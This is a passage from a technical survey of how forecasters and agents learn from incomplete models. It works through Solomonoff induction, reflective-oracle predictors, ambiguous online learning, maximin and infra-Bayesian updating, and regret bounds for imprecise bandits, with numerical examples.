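The theorem's main weakness is that it holds only in the limit, so we can't use it to work out how many pairs the forecaster must see before it gives correct copies a probability of 0.9. Kosoy also doesn't consider computational limits, and the proof shows that suitable prices exist without giving a practical way to find them.

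### Why Solomonoff induction can fail on the copied bits

It would be convenient if Solomonoff induction learned partial regularities, because it needs no list of incomplete models. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if it converges to the correct predictions on all computable patterns. Solomonoff's mixture meets this standard, but the standard doesn't cover the copied bits when the free bits are uncomputable. Lattimore and colleagues found that the normalised predictor still learns the copied bits in that case, while the unnormalised one can fail to.

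The raw predictor gives a string x the weight M(x), the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with x. Since some of these programs print nothing after x, the predictor in effect gives some probability to the sequence ending at x.

This probability can come close to 1. Suppose we fix a number n and build a string bit by bit. Whenever we find that one of the string's two one-bit continuations has a weight above 2⁻ⁿ, we add the opposite bit. Each addition discards more than 2⁻ⁿ of the total weight, so the string must eventually stop growing. When it stops, its two continuations have a combined weight of at most 2^(1−n). A short program that contains n can carry out the same construction, print the string and then run forever without printing another bit. For n = 100, the program needs about 13 bits to specify n, plus a constant. The string therefore has a weight of at least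 about 2⁻¹³, up to a constant factor, while its continuations have a combined weight of at most 2⁻⁹⁹.

Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together for larger and larger n, so the raw predictor repeatedly assigns a probability close to 1 to the sequence being over. They then write every bit twice so that the sequence obeys the copying rule. At infinitely many of the copies, the raw predictor still gives the end of the sequence a probability above some fixed positive number, so its probability for the correct copy cannot converge to 1.

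Normalisation excludes the programs that print nothing more, so only the weights of the correct and the wrong copy matter. Because the copying rule is computable, a machine can monitor a program's output and stop it right after the first wrong copy. This turns every program that prints the wrong copy into one that prints exactly the string ending in that copy and stops. Along any infinite sequence, consider the programs that print at least the first n bits. The share of their weight that belongs to programs that print exactly those bits and stop tends to zero as n grows. Changing the last bit of a string alters the weight of the programs that stop there by at most a constant factor. The weight of the wrong copy therefore becomes negligible compared with that of the correct one.

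The raw predictor's failure is fairly mild. Both versions eventually assign a far higher probability to the correct copy than to the wrong one, so either can be used to name the likelier bit. The positive result for the normalised version requires the rule to either make a prediction or explicitly abstain after every history. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the result fails for rules that may run forever instead of abstaining. They also left open whether the normalised predictor learns random patterns, such as copies that are correct 90% of the time.

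### A rate from a predictor with a reflective oracle

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that a different predictor learns random patterns and bounds how often it goes wrong. The predictor can query a reflective oracle, an idealised device that researchers also use to model players who reason about one another. A program can query the oracle to find out whether another program will output 1 with a probability above some threshold, even if that other program also queries the oracle. When the probability exactly equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. If it could not, a program could look up the predictor's forecast and always do the opposite. The random answers solve the same problem that continuity solves in the betting argument.

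The oracle also divides up the probability that the raw Solomonoff predictor loses when programs never produce an output. More importantly, the best predictor for programs with this oracle, called ξ, is itself one of those programs. Any computable rule for revising ξ's forecasts therefore defines another hypothesis in the class that ξ has to match. Ordinary Solomonoff induction lacks this property because its predictor is harder to compute than its hypotheses.

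Kusum considers models that restrict the probability of a 1 to an interval [l, u], which may depend on the history in any computable way. For the copied bits, the interval is [0, 1] at a free bit and a single point at a copy. The proof compares ξ with a corrected forecaster that keeps ξ's forecast when it lies in the interval and otherwise moves it to the nearest endpoint. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the interval's endpoints, the corrected forecaster's total log loss is at most (K + C) ln 2 lower than ξ's, where the constant C doesn't depend on the model.

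But the correction helps on average in every environment that satisfies the model. Suppose the interval is [0.8, 1] and ξ forecasts 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 0.8. If the true probability is 0.8, the correction lowers the expected log loss by about 0.092. If the true probability is 0.95, the reduction is about 0.239. In general, correcting a forecast that lies a distance d outside the interval saves at least 2d² on average. If dₜ is this distance in round t, then

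2 E[d₁² + d₂² + …] ≤ (K + C) ln 2.

The expected number of forecasts more than ε outside the interval, over all time, is therefore at most

(K + C) ln 2 / (2ε²).

If K + C were 100 bits, the bound would be about 3,466 forecasts for ε = 0.1 and about 347,000 for ε = 0.01. These figures only illustrate how the bound scales, since Kusum gives no value for C.

The same comparison gives a stronger result for the copied bits. The corrected forecaster has no loss on the copies and matches ξ everywhere else, so ξ's total log loss on the copies is at most (K + C) ln 2, or about 69 when K + C is 100 bits. The same bound applies to the sum of ξ's unsquared errors on the copies.

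Kusum's result also covers random patterns, because an interval consisting of the single point 0.9 describes a bit that is 1 with probability 0.9. The result does not settle Lattimore and colleagues' question about the ordinary predictor. Kusum also extends the result to events that depend on the next m bits, for which the bound grows slightly faster than m. If the constants again added up to 100 bits, the bound for a horizon of ten bits would allow about 36,000 forecasts more than 0.1 outside the interval.

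Even on the free bits, ξ's forecasts are *calibrated*. If ξ forecasts a probability close to 70% infinitely often, then in the long run about 70% of those bits are 1s. This holds on every sequence, although the test must gradually give less weight to forecasts near the edges of the range it considers. Such forecasts cannot stay too low, because a hypothesis that raised them slightly would then gain on ξ without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved related properties for logical induction, but one result shows only that the average error keeps returning close to zero, and their convergence result requires a condition on feedback. Kusum's predictor sees every outcome before its next forecast.

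Kusum's models are narrower than Kosoy's because they concern only bits and restrict the probability of one event at a time. The result comes from a fellowship report, though the main proof is short and uses standard inequalities. The more serious limitation is that ξ is not computable, so the bound shows what a forecaster with unlimited computation could learn from the available data, but not what a small agent could learn.

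### Counting mistakes when models list what is possible

An incomplete model can also list the outcomes it permits without assigning them probabilities. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of predicting a car's motion. The laws of physics and the car's design limit where it can be a moment later, but they don't determine what the driver will do.

In each round, the learner sees a situation x and predicts a set of labels. It then observes one label y. The true hypothesis h permits a set of labels h(x), and the prediction is correct if

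y ∈ prediction ⊆ h(x).

The prediction must include what happened and exclude everything the true hypothesis forbids. The learner can therefore make a mistake by being too confident or too vague. It may never find out that it was too vague, because it doesn't see h(x). Kosoy doesn't require the prediction to equal h(x), since some permitted labels may never occur.

Any class of hypotheses over finitely many labels belongs to one of three groups, according to how many mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case over N rounds:

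| If the learner sees only the label | If the learner also saw the permitted set | Worst-case mistakes in N rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number of mistakes | Limited number of mistakes | Constant for large N |
| Unlimited | Limited | About √N, up to logarithmic factors |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | N |

Kosoy defines the *ambiguous Littlestone dimension*, which equals the exact limit for a learner that sees only the label. The ordinary *Littlestone dimension* gives the corresponding limit for a learner that also sees the permitted set after each round.

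In one of Kosoy's examples from the √N group, situations are numbers and labels are 0 or 1. The label must be 1 at one unknown number k, and can be either 0 or 1 at every other number. If the learner saw the permitted set, it could predict {0, 1} at every new number and would make only one mistake, at k. If it doesn't see the set, a run of 1s at some number could mean that the number is k or could be a coincidence.

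Suppose the learner predicts {0, 1} the first 100 times a number appears and then, if every label there has been 1, switches to predicting {1}. Its predictions are too vague at most 100 times, all at k. At any other number, it can be overconfident only once, because a single 0 proves that both labels are possible. Each such mistake requires at least 101 rounds at that number. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner therefore makes fewer than 200 mistakes. Kosoy's lower bound shows that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100. Random predictions can reduce the number of mistakes only by a factor that doesn't depend on N.

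The missing information also makes finite classes harder to learn. A learner can find the true hypothesis among 1,000 with at most 9 mistakes if each permits a single label, but it may make as many as 999 if they permit sets of labels. In Kosoy's example, forcing that many mistakes takes a million rounds. For shorter tasks, Kosoy gives an algorithm whose mistakes over N rounds grow at most like √(N log m) for m hypotheses and a fixed set of labels. For each hypothesis that still fits the data, the algorithm counts how often its predictions would have been too vague if that hypothesis were true, and gives more weight to hypotheses with higher counts. In the example above, the hypothesis that a given number is k gains weight each time the learner predicts {0, 1} for that number, until the learner rules out 0.

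The same three groups appear in *apple tasting*, an older problem in which a learner gets feedback only when it predicts 1. People likewise find out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. Kosoy proves that every apple-tasting problem translates into an ambiguous one with the same worst-case number of mistakes.

All these bounds require the class to contain a true hypothesis, though it has to be true only about what is possible. Kosoy reports that preliminary attempts to remove this requirement suggest the classical methods do not carry over. Both of Kosoy's algorithms discard a hypothesis as soon as an observation contradicts it, so a single miscopied bit would permanently eliminate the copying rule.

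## How should an agent act on a model that leaves things open?

A forecaster can leave part of its model open, but an agent has to choose an action even when its incomplete model does not determine the expected reward of each choice. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing the next free bit of the copied sequence. Its model allows any probability that this bit is a 1, so the expected reward of guessing 1 could be anything from 0 to 1.

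### The maximin rule

The *maximin rule* ranks each policy by its lowest expected reward in any environment the model allows, and picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest. For an incomplete model M, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

min over μ in M of E(reward | μ, π).

The *maximin value* of M is the highest expected reward the agent can guarantee in every environment that satisfies M. For the free bit, always guessing 1 guarantees nothing, while guessing by a fair coin toss guarantees 1/2, as long as the bit does not depend on the toss.

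Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, treat the choice as a game against a bookie who picks the distribution from the set. They show that, in finite problems, the agent's strategy in any equilibrium of this game follows the maximin rule. When the set is convex, it also contains a distribution under which the maximin policy maximises ordinary expected reward. For the free bit, this distribution is a fair coin. But an agent who believed the bit was a fair coin would have no reason to randomise, since every guess would have an expected reward of 1/2.

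Aryal and colleagues built a small agent that follows the maximin rule and tested it on a choice between two levers, or *arms*. In each round, an unknown mechanism sets the first arm's probability of success somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second arm's between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst case is 0.3 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, so the agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4.

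A Bayesian agent has to add a prior to these intervals. If it is certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it pulls the first arm, and it may earn 0.3 per round when the second arm would have earned it 0.8. Aryal and colleagues found that their agent had lower worst-case regret than Bayesians who were certain of one corner of the permitted range. This was an easy comparison to win, and they acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also always pull the second arm.

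Kosoy's early objection to the rule applies here, because no record of past success would make the agent switch to the first arm. That is reasonable if the mechanism might lower the arm's probability as soon as the agent pulled it, but the agent would behave the same way if the probabilities never changed. If they were fixed at 0.3 and 0.4, each pull of the first arm would lose 0.1 of reward in expectation, so a policy that tried it even once could not guarantee an average of 0.4. An agent that applies the maximin rule to a single incomplete model may therefore refuse an experiment that would lose it little reward and could teach it a lot.

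### Robust planning and lower expectations

Operations researchers use the same rule for planning over many steps. In a *Markov decision process*, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a *robust* Markov decision process, they determine only a set of possible probabilities. Aryal and colleagues trace this approach to papers that Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published in 2005. If the environment can choose from these sets independently at each state and action, the value V of a state s satisfies

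V(s) = max over actions a of min over P in 𝒫(s,a) of [r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′)V(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor and 𝒫(s,a) the set of permitted probabilities for the next state s′.

For example, a machine earns 2 per step if it runs fast and 1 if it runs slowly. It breaks with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 per step at the fast setting, and between 0 and 0.1 at the slow one. A broken machine earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the worst-case value of always running fast is 2/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 3.6, and that of always running slowly is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3. An agent following the maximin rule therefore chooses the slow setting.

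In the study of imprecise probability, the *lower expectation* of a quantity is its smallest expected value over a set of distributions. Grünwald and Halpern note that closed convex sets of distributions correspond one to one with the lower expectations that satisfy a few consistency conditions, so an agent can work with either.

Lower expectations do not add up the way ordinary expectations do. A ticket that pays a dollar if the next free bit is 1 has a lower expectation of zero, and so does a ticket that pays a dollar if the bit is 0, but the two together always pay a dollar. Similarly, a plan with several branches can guarantee more than its branches do separately, so an agent can choose badly if, after observing something, it considers only the branch it is on.

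### How updating can make an agent abandon its best plan

In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, an agent has to predict a bit Y that is 1 with probability 2/3. It first sees another bit X but doesn't know how X and Y are related. Before looking at X, its best plan is to predict 1 whatever X turns out to be. This prediction is correct with probability 2/3 in every environment the model allows.

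Suppose the agent sees that X is 0. The obvious update is to condition each distribution in the model on this observation. Y always equals X under some of these distributions and always differs from X under others, so after the update the probability that Y is 1 can be anything from 0 to 1. Under the maximin rule the agent then tosses a coin, which guarantees only a 1/2 chance of being right. The same happens if X is 1, so the agent knows in advance that it will abandon its plan whatever it sees.

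The update loses a connection between the branches. If Y is less likely than 2/3 to be 1 after X = 0, it must be more likely than 2/3 to be 1 after X = 1, because the overall probability is 2/3. Grünwald and Halpern see no real inconsistency between the plan and the coin toss, because they belong to different games. The agent should keep to its plan if the bookie has to pick a distribution before X appears, and toss the coin if the bookie can wait until X appears.

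They also prove that conditioning each distribution is safe when the set is *rectangular*, meaning that it contains every combination of a permitted distribution for X with permitted distributions for Y after each value of X. Robust Markov decision processes usually assume something similar, which is why their values can satisfy the equation above. But an agent that enlarges its model to make it rectangular can lose information. In the example, the smallest rectangular set that contains the model is the set of all distributions over X and Y, so the agent would no longer know that Y is 1 with probability 2/3.

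### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the original model and makes the agent keep track of the branches it did not reach. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, explain this with an example (Diffractor is Alex Appel's username). The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments, called COPY and REVERSE HEADS, and assigns no probabilities to them. The rewards are:

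| Coin | Agent's answer | COPY | REVERSE HEADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | "Heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | "Tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | "Heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails | "Tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

If the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", since this helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. If it also says "tails" when the coin lands heads, its expected reward is 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it is guaranteed at least 0.5 in expectation. If it says "heads" instead, its expected reward is 1 in COPY but 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so it is guaranteed only 0.25. The best plan is therefore to always say "tails".

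If the coin lands heads and the agent conditions each environment separately, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails".

The infra-Bayesian agent stores each element of its model as a scaled measure plus an offset, written (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale and b is a fixed amount of reward. The element's value for a policy is λ times the policy's expected reward under μ, plus b. An ordinary distribution has λ = 1 and b = 0. After an observation, the agent updates in three steps:

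1. It removes the part of each measure that the observation has ruled out, without scaling the remainder back up. What is left of a measure is therefore smaller if the observation was less likely under it.
2. It adds to each offset the expected reward that its plan would have earned on the branches it has just removed.
3. It subtracts one number from all the offsets, and then divides all the measures and offsets by another. It chooses these numbers so that a constant reward of 0 has a lower expectation of 0 and a constant reward of 1 has a lower expectation of 1.

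When the coin lands heads, the first step leaves each measure with a total of 1/2. The second step adds what saying "tails" would have contributed if the coin had landed tails, which is an offset of 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The guarantees are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the toss. The third step subtracts 0.25 from each and doubles the result, giving 0 and 0.5, so "tails" is still better.

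This works in general because the first two steps only move reward between the measure and the offset. For any policy that follows the plan on the discarded branches, the expected reward on the remaining branch plus the offset equals the policy's original value. The worst case over all elements therefore stays the same, and so does the ranking of policies. An agent whose updates preserve this ranking is *dynamically consistent*.

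Diffractor and Vanessa consider only deterministic policies, for which updating each environment separately produces a tie. Separate updating does more harm if the agent can randomise. After seeing heads, an agent that had updated this way would say "heads" half the time, which lowers the value its whole plan guarantees to 0.5. The best plan says "heads" only a quarter of the time when the coin lands heads and guarantees 0.625. The agent with offsets follows that plan.

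The two environments in this example make heads equally likely, so the scale doesn't affect the choice. adamShimi (2021) explains in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* that conditioning each distribution separately also discards how well each one predicted the observation. Suppose distribution A gave an observation a probability of 50%, distribution B gave it 1%, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With scales but no offsets, B's value could never exceed 0.01, so B would almost always be the worst case, and the agent would plan for the distribution that the evidence had nearly ruled out.

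The offsets correct this. If the plan would have earned an average of 0.5 on the other branches under either distribution, the offsets are 0.25 for A and 0.495 for B. Depending on what the agent does, A's value now ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 and B's ranges only from 0.495 to 0.505, so B has little influence on the choice.

When there is only one distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. The third step removes the offset entirely and divides the measure by the probability of the observation, which leaves the usual conditional distribution. When Aryal and colleagues gave their agent a single measure, its regret exactly matched that of an ordinary Bayesian agent in four test problems. *elementary infra bayesianism* points out that if the discarded branches are worth nothing, the update is basically Bayes' rule applied to each distribution, except that they all share one scaling factor.

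The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent of this rule in 1993. The rule is practical for small problems. If the corners of a set determine all its worst cases, Aryal and colleagues' agent only has to store and update those corners, because the first two steps never create new ones.

Consistency makes an agent's beliefs depend on its rewards and plans. Two agents with the same model and the same observations can end up with different offsets because their goals differ. The agent also has to know what reward it would have received on branches it never reached, and adamShimi notes that the update does not solve the problem of computing this.

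### Alternatives to the maximin rule

Before infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy proposed keeping the usual rule of maximising expected reward and taking the probabilities from a betting market like the one in the forecasting theorem. The agent could then use a regularity for long-term planning without knowing the rest of the environment. But a forecast can be consistent with a true model and still lead to a bad choice. In the two-armed problem, a forecast of 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second is consistent with the intervals. An agent that relies on this forecast pulls the first arm and may earn only 0.3.

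Kosoy expected such an agent to be *Pareto optimal* in the long run, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every permitted environment and better in some. This is a weak standard. Always pulling the first arm meets it, because no other policy does as well when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. Kosoy's proposal also left open how the agent should explore, which matters because the market gets no feedback on forecasts about actions the agent never takes.

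*Minimax regret*, which Kosoy favoured at first, compares each policy with the best one for each environment and minimises the largest shortfall. With two arms, the agent should pull the first one 3/8 of the time:

| Policy | Guaranteed reward per round | Largest possible regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull the first arm | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Always pull the second arm (maximin) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
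| Pull the first arm 3/8 of the time (minimax regret) | 0.3625 | 0.1875 |

An agent that needs a secure income should prefer the second row, while one that worries about missed opportunities should prefer the third. Offsets can make the maximin rule reproduce minimax regret. If each environment's offset is 1 minus the best expected reward there, a policy's worst-case value equals 1 minus its largest regret. The model then depends on the agent's goal, as the update does.

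Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proposed the opposite approach, *optimism*. Their agent starts with laws that may each predict only some features of the environment, and combines them into complete environments. It then follows the best policy for the most favourable combination consistent with its observations. If the expected reward does not appear, the agent learns that some law is false. An optimistic agent therefore explores, unlike the maximin agent with two arms.

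Optimism does not protect the agent while it is learning, however. An optimist would run the machine from the earlier example at the fast setting, because its best case is worth about 10.5, compared with 10 for the slow setting. If the true chance of breaking is 0.5 per step, the machine will probably break before the agent has learned much. Sunehag and Hutter's guarantees also require some combination of the laws to describe the environment completely. An interval that leaves its contents open forever does not meet this condition.

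### How costly is pessimism?

Critics of the maximin rule object that it makes an agent prepare for disasters that will probably never happen. Grünwald and Halpern reply that the rule often leads to the same choice a Bayesian would make after spreading probability as evenly as the known constraints allow, and people don't usually call such a Bayesian a pessimist. In the choice between two arms, for example, a uniform prior also favours the second arm. But a second experiment by Aryal and colleagues shows that an agent can lose a lot by following maximin when the two approaches lead to different choices.

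Again there are two arms. One succeeds with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent only has to work that out. In a risky world, the better-looking arm is a trap that sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which, but no prior over whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents have priors over both. The greedy ones among them always pull the arm with the higher expected reward.

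| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

These figures imply runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time an agent pulls the trap. A pull of the trap then yields 9.6 less on average than a pull of the other arm, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls it once in a risky world. The Bayesian with the wrong prior typically pulls it more than 60 times, as we would expect if it continued until the first catastrophe. Thompson sampling barely helps, with a median regret of 595.2.

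In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It works out which arm succeeds more often and then avoids it, because that arm would be the trap if the world were risky. The median doesn't reflect the rare risky runs, but they would add only about 6 to the Bayesian agent's average regret, which would still be much lower than the infra-Bayesian agent's.

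The Bayesian fails in the risky worlds only if its prior is very inaccurate. If p is the probability that the world is risky, the better-looking arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10p, which is below 0.3 whenever p is above 4%. A Bayesian that started with p at 10% or 50% would therefore also have been cautious once it knew which arm was which. The experiment shows that the maximin rule protects an agent that would otherwise be almost certain of something false, but not that the rule does better than a Bayesian who is merely unsure.

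Infra-Bayesians have a further reply to the charge of pessimism. The agent in this experiment had a single incomplete model, but the theory allows a prior over many. As Kosoy told Filan, the host of AXRP, the worst case then applies only within each model. With prior weights wᵢ on models Mᵢ, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ wᵢ × min over μ in Mᵢ of E(reward | μ, π).

Under this rule, a model in which disaster happens no matter what the agent does has no effect on the agent's choices, because the model adds the same amount to the value of every policy. If the agent instead put the disaster into the same set as its ordinary expectations, the disaster would be the worst case for every policy, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one policy over another.

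A prior over models can also make experiments worthwhile. In the first problem with two arms, suppose the agent gives some weight to a second, narrower model, in which the first arm always succeeds with probability at least 0.6. The agent could pull the first arm until its successes fall 150 short of 60% of its pulls, and then switch permanently to the second arm. Compared with always pulling the second arm for 10,000 rounds, this policy guarantees about 2,000 more successes if the narrower model is true, and about 50 fewer if only the original model is true. A prior weight of 3% on the narrower model is therefore enough to make the test worthwhile. In this way, the agent can benefit from the most informative model that turns out to be true.

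This reply helps less with the trap. If the agent adds a model that contains only safe worlds, then once it knows which arm is which, it will choose the better-looking arm for an immediate gain only if that model has a weight above 96%. The choice therefore depends on the prior again, with the same 4% threshold as for the Bayesian. Each pull to test that arm also loses 9.6 in expectation if the world is risky and gains only 0.4 if it is safe. Even 100 pulls without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of safety, because the trap produces that result 37% of the time.

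## How fast can an agent learn an incomplete model by trial and error?

A prior over incomplete models can make an experiment worthwhile, but it does not determine how much reward an agent loses while learning which models it can rely on. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have proved bounds on this loss for an agent that faces the same kind of decision every round. Because each round starts afresh, no action is a trap. Guarantees for a single endless interaction need further conditions.

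### Maximin regret

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that takes an action a in each round, receives an observation o, and computes a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1. A model M gives each action a convex set M(a) of distributions over observations. An environment satisfies M if, after any history and for any action a, the next observation comes from a distribution in M(a).

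Learning theorists call whatever picks this distribution *nature*. Nature may pick a new distribution from the set in every round, responding to everything the agent has done in whatever way hurts the agent most. In the earlier choice between two arms, for example, the first arm might succeed 70% of the time until the agent comes to rely on it, and 30% of the time after that.

Let v(M) be the maximin value of M for one round. An algorithm's *maximin regret* against M over T rounds is

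REG(M, T) = max over environments satisfying M of (T·v(M) − E[r₁ + … + r_T]).

An action may cause nature to behave worse for the rest of the interaction, but v(M) is already calculated for the worst behaviour that M allows. Appel and Kosoy prefer this benchmark to best-in-hindsight regret, which has a lower bound exponential in the horizon.

The agent does not know which models are true, so a useful algorithm needs low regret against every model in its class. Suppose the class contains the original model of the two arms, with a maximin value of 0.4, and the narrower one in which the first arm always succeeds with probability at least 0.6, and that the algorithm's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 500 against each. If only the original model is true, the agent can expect at least 4,000 − 500 = 3,500 successes. If both are true, it can expect at least 6,000 − 500 = 5,500. In general, the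 agent's expected total reward is at least the highest maximin value among the true models, multiplied by the number of rounds, minus the regret bound. The agent may do better if the environment is more favorable than the true models require, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

### Imprecise bandits

In a *bandit* problem, the agent chooses among the same arms in every round. Each arm of an ordinary bandit has a fixed, unknown distribution of outcomes. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) instead gives each arm a fixed, unknown set of distributions.

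In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets the durations of its traffic lights every day. In a simplified version, the residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The expected total number of beach and cinema trips is constant, and so is the expected traffic on the third road. A hypothesis consists of these two constants. The split between beach and cinema may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves.

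Suppose beach drivers face 30 seconds of red and 60 of green. A third of them have to stop, for 15 seconds on average, so the average wait is 5 seconds. If cinema drivers face 60 seconds of each, their average wait is 15 seconds, and the worst case for the residents is that everyone goes to the cinema. The agent needs the two constants to calculate this worst case, but it doesn't have to predict how many drivers will go to each place. An ordinary bandit model would need a fixed distribution, and the usual methods for handling rewards that change over time need either finitely many arms or rewards that vary regularly with the arm. Here drivers might change their habits abruptly when a light's duration crosses some threshold.

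Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (for "imprecise upper confidence bound"), keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far and repeats four steps:

1. Find the remaining hypothesis with the highest maximin value.
2. Pull the best arm under that hypothesis repeatedly, and average the outcomes.
3. Stop when the average is precise enough to shrink the set of hypotheses substantially.
4. Discard every hypothesis that the average outcome contradicts by more than a margin proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of pulls.

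The agent is therefore optimistic when it chooses between hypotheses and pessimistic within each one. If the chosen hypothesis keeps fitting the observations, the agent's average reward is roughly at least that hypothesis's maximin value. That value is no lower than the true hypothesis's, so the agent has little regret. If the hypothesis stops fitting, the agent can discard it.

The averages are reliable even though nature reacts to the past, because every distribution nature can pick has the same expected traffic on the third road. The daily deviations therefore cancel out over time. If we scale this traffic to lie between 0 and 1, the average is typically within 0.05 of the true constant after 100 days, and within 0.005 after 10,000.

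Over N rounds, IUCB's regret is at most of order

R·D_Z²·D_W^(5/6)·√N / S + D_Z²·C,

up to logarithmic factors. C is the range of the rewards. For three of the other four parameters, Kosoy also gives a minimum that no algorithm's bound can avoid if it uses the same parameters and grows like √N:

| Parameter | Meaning | Factor in IUCB's bound | Unavoidable factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_Z | Dimension of the space of hypotheses | D_Z² | D_Z |
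| D_W | Number of linear conditions each hypothesis puts on the expected outcome | D_W^(5/6) | Unknown |
| R | How unevenly these conditions respond to changes in the outcome | R | R^(1/3) |
| S | Sine of the smallest angle at which a hypothesis's set meets the edge of the possible outcomes | 1/S | Nearly √(1/S) |

The role of S is easiest to see if the possible outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and a hypothesis restricts the expected outcome to a line through the disc. S is 1 for a line through the centre and about 0.014 for a line 0.9999 from the centre, which crosses the disc in a very short chord. A small error in the position of the second line moves the ends of its chord about 71 times as far. The worst case is often at one of these ends, so the agent has to locate the line very precisely to know what it can guarantee.

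IUCB also requires each hypothesis to consist of equations rather than inequalities. An average outcome of 0.8 over many rounds refutes the claim that the expected value is 0.7, but not the claim that it is at least 0.7. Kosoy gives a family of inequalities in D dimensions for which every algorithm's regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). The exponent is 0.8 for D = 11 and approaches 1 as D increases.

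Regret is much lower in the long run if wrong hypotheses are easy to detect. Suppose that whenever an overoptimistic hypothesis leads the agent to a bad arm, the expected outcomes that hypothesis allows for the arm are at least a distance g from those the true hypothesis allows. IUCB's regret then grows only like (ln N)/g. Some repeated zero-sum games with unknown payoffs meet this condition, and older algorithms guarantee regret of order √N for them. But for two players with three moves each, the factor multiplying (ln N)/g is about 255,000, even before including constant factors. Even with g = 1, the older guarantee is better for roughly the first 20 trillion rounds.

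### The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient

IUCB depends on linear structure, but Appel and Kosoy's later method applies to model classes in general. It starts from a forecast M̄, which gives a distribution over observations for each action, and measures how far the forecast is from each model.

An ordinary distance would be misleading here. If a model allows any success probability from 0.7 to 1, a forecast of 0.8 is entirely consistent with it, although the model also contains distributions far from 0.8. Appel and Kosoy therefore use a one-sided distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ:

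D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

This distance is zero whenever Φ contains Ψ. The distance between two single distributions μ and ν is the *Hellinger distance*, whose square is half the sum of (√μ(o) − √ν(o))² over all observations o. A forecast of 0.8 is at distance zero from the model above. For a forecast of 0.6, the nearest permitted value is 0.7, so the squared distance is about 0.0055.

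The next question is whether the agent can act well on this forecast while it is still unsure which models are true. Imagine that the agent chooses a probability p(a) for each action, and a critic then names models whose guarantees the agent is failing to match. The critic gives these models weights μ(M) that add up to at most 1. On average over the weights and the agent's actions, the squared distance from the forecast to the models must not exceed ε². The *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient* is the largest average shortfall the critic can show when the agent chooses p as well as possible:

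dec_ε(𝓗, M̄) = min over p, max over μ of E[v(M) − r̄(a)], subject to E[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

Here 𝓗 is the class of models and r̄(a) is the forecast reward of action a. The coefficient of the whole class, dec_ε(𝓗), is the value for the worst possible forecast.

For example, suppose there are two arms and two models. In both models, the first arm succeeds exactly half the time. The first model puts no constraint on the second arm's success rate, while the second model requires it to be at least 70%. The maximin value is 0.5 for the first model and 0.7 for the second. The forecast success rate is 0.5 for the first arm and 0.3 for the second.

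If the agent never pulls the second arm, its observations give no evidence against the more demanding model, so the critic can put all the weight on that model and show a shortfall of 0.2. If the agent always pulls the second arm, the critic can put very little weight on the more demanding model. But the agent's forecast reward is then only 0.3, and the first model, which is consistent with the forecast, is enough to show a shortfall of 0.2. For ε = 0.01, the agent does best by pulling the second arm about 3.5% of the time. This lowers its forecast reward by 0.007 and limits the critic to a weight of 3.5% on the more demanding model, which adds another 0.007 to the shortfall. The coefficient for this forecast is therefore about 0.014. Halving ε halves both the exploration and the coefficient.

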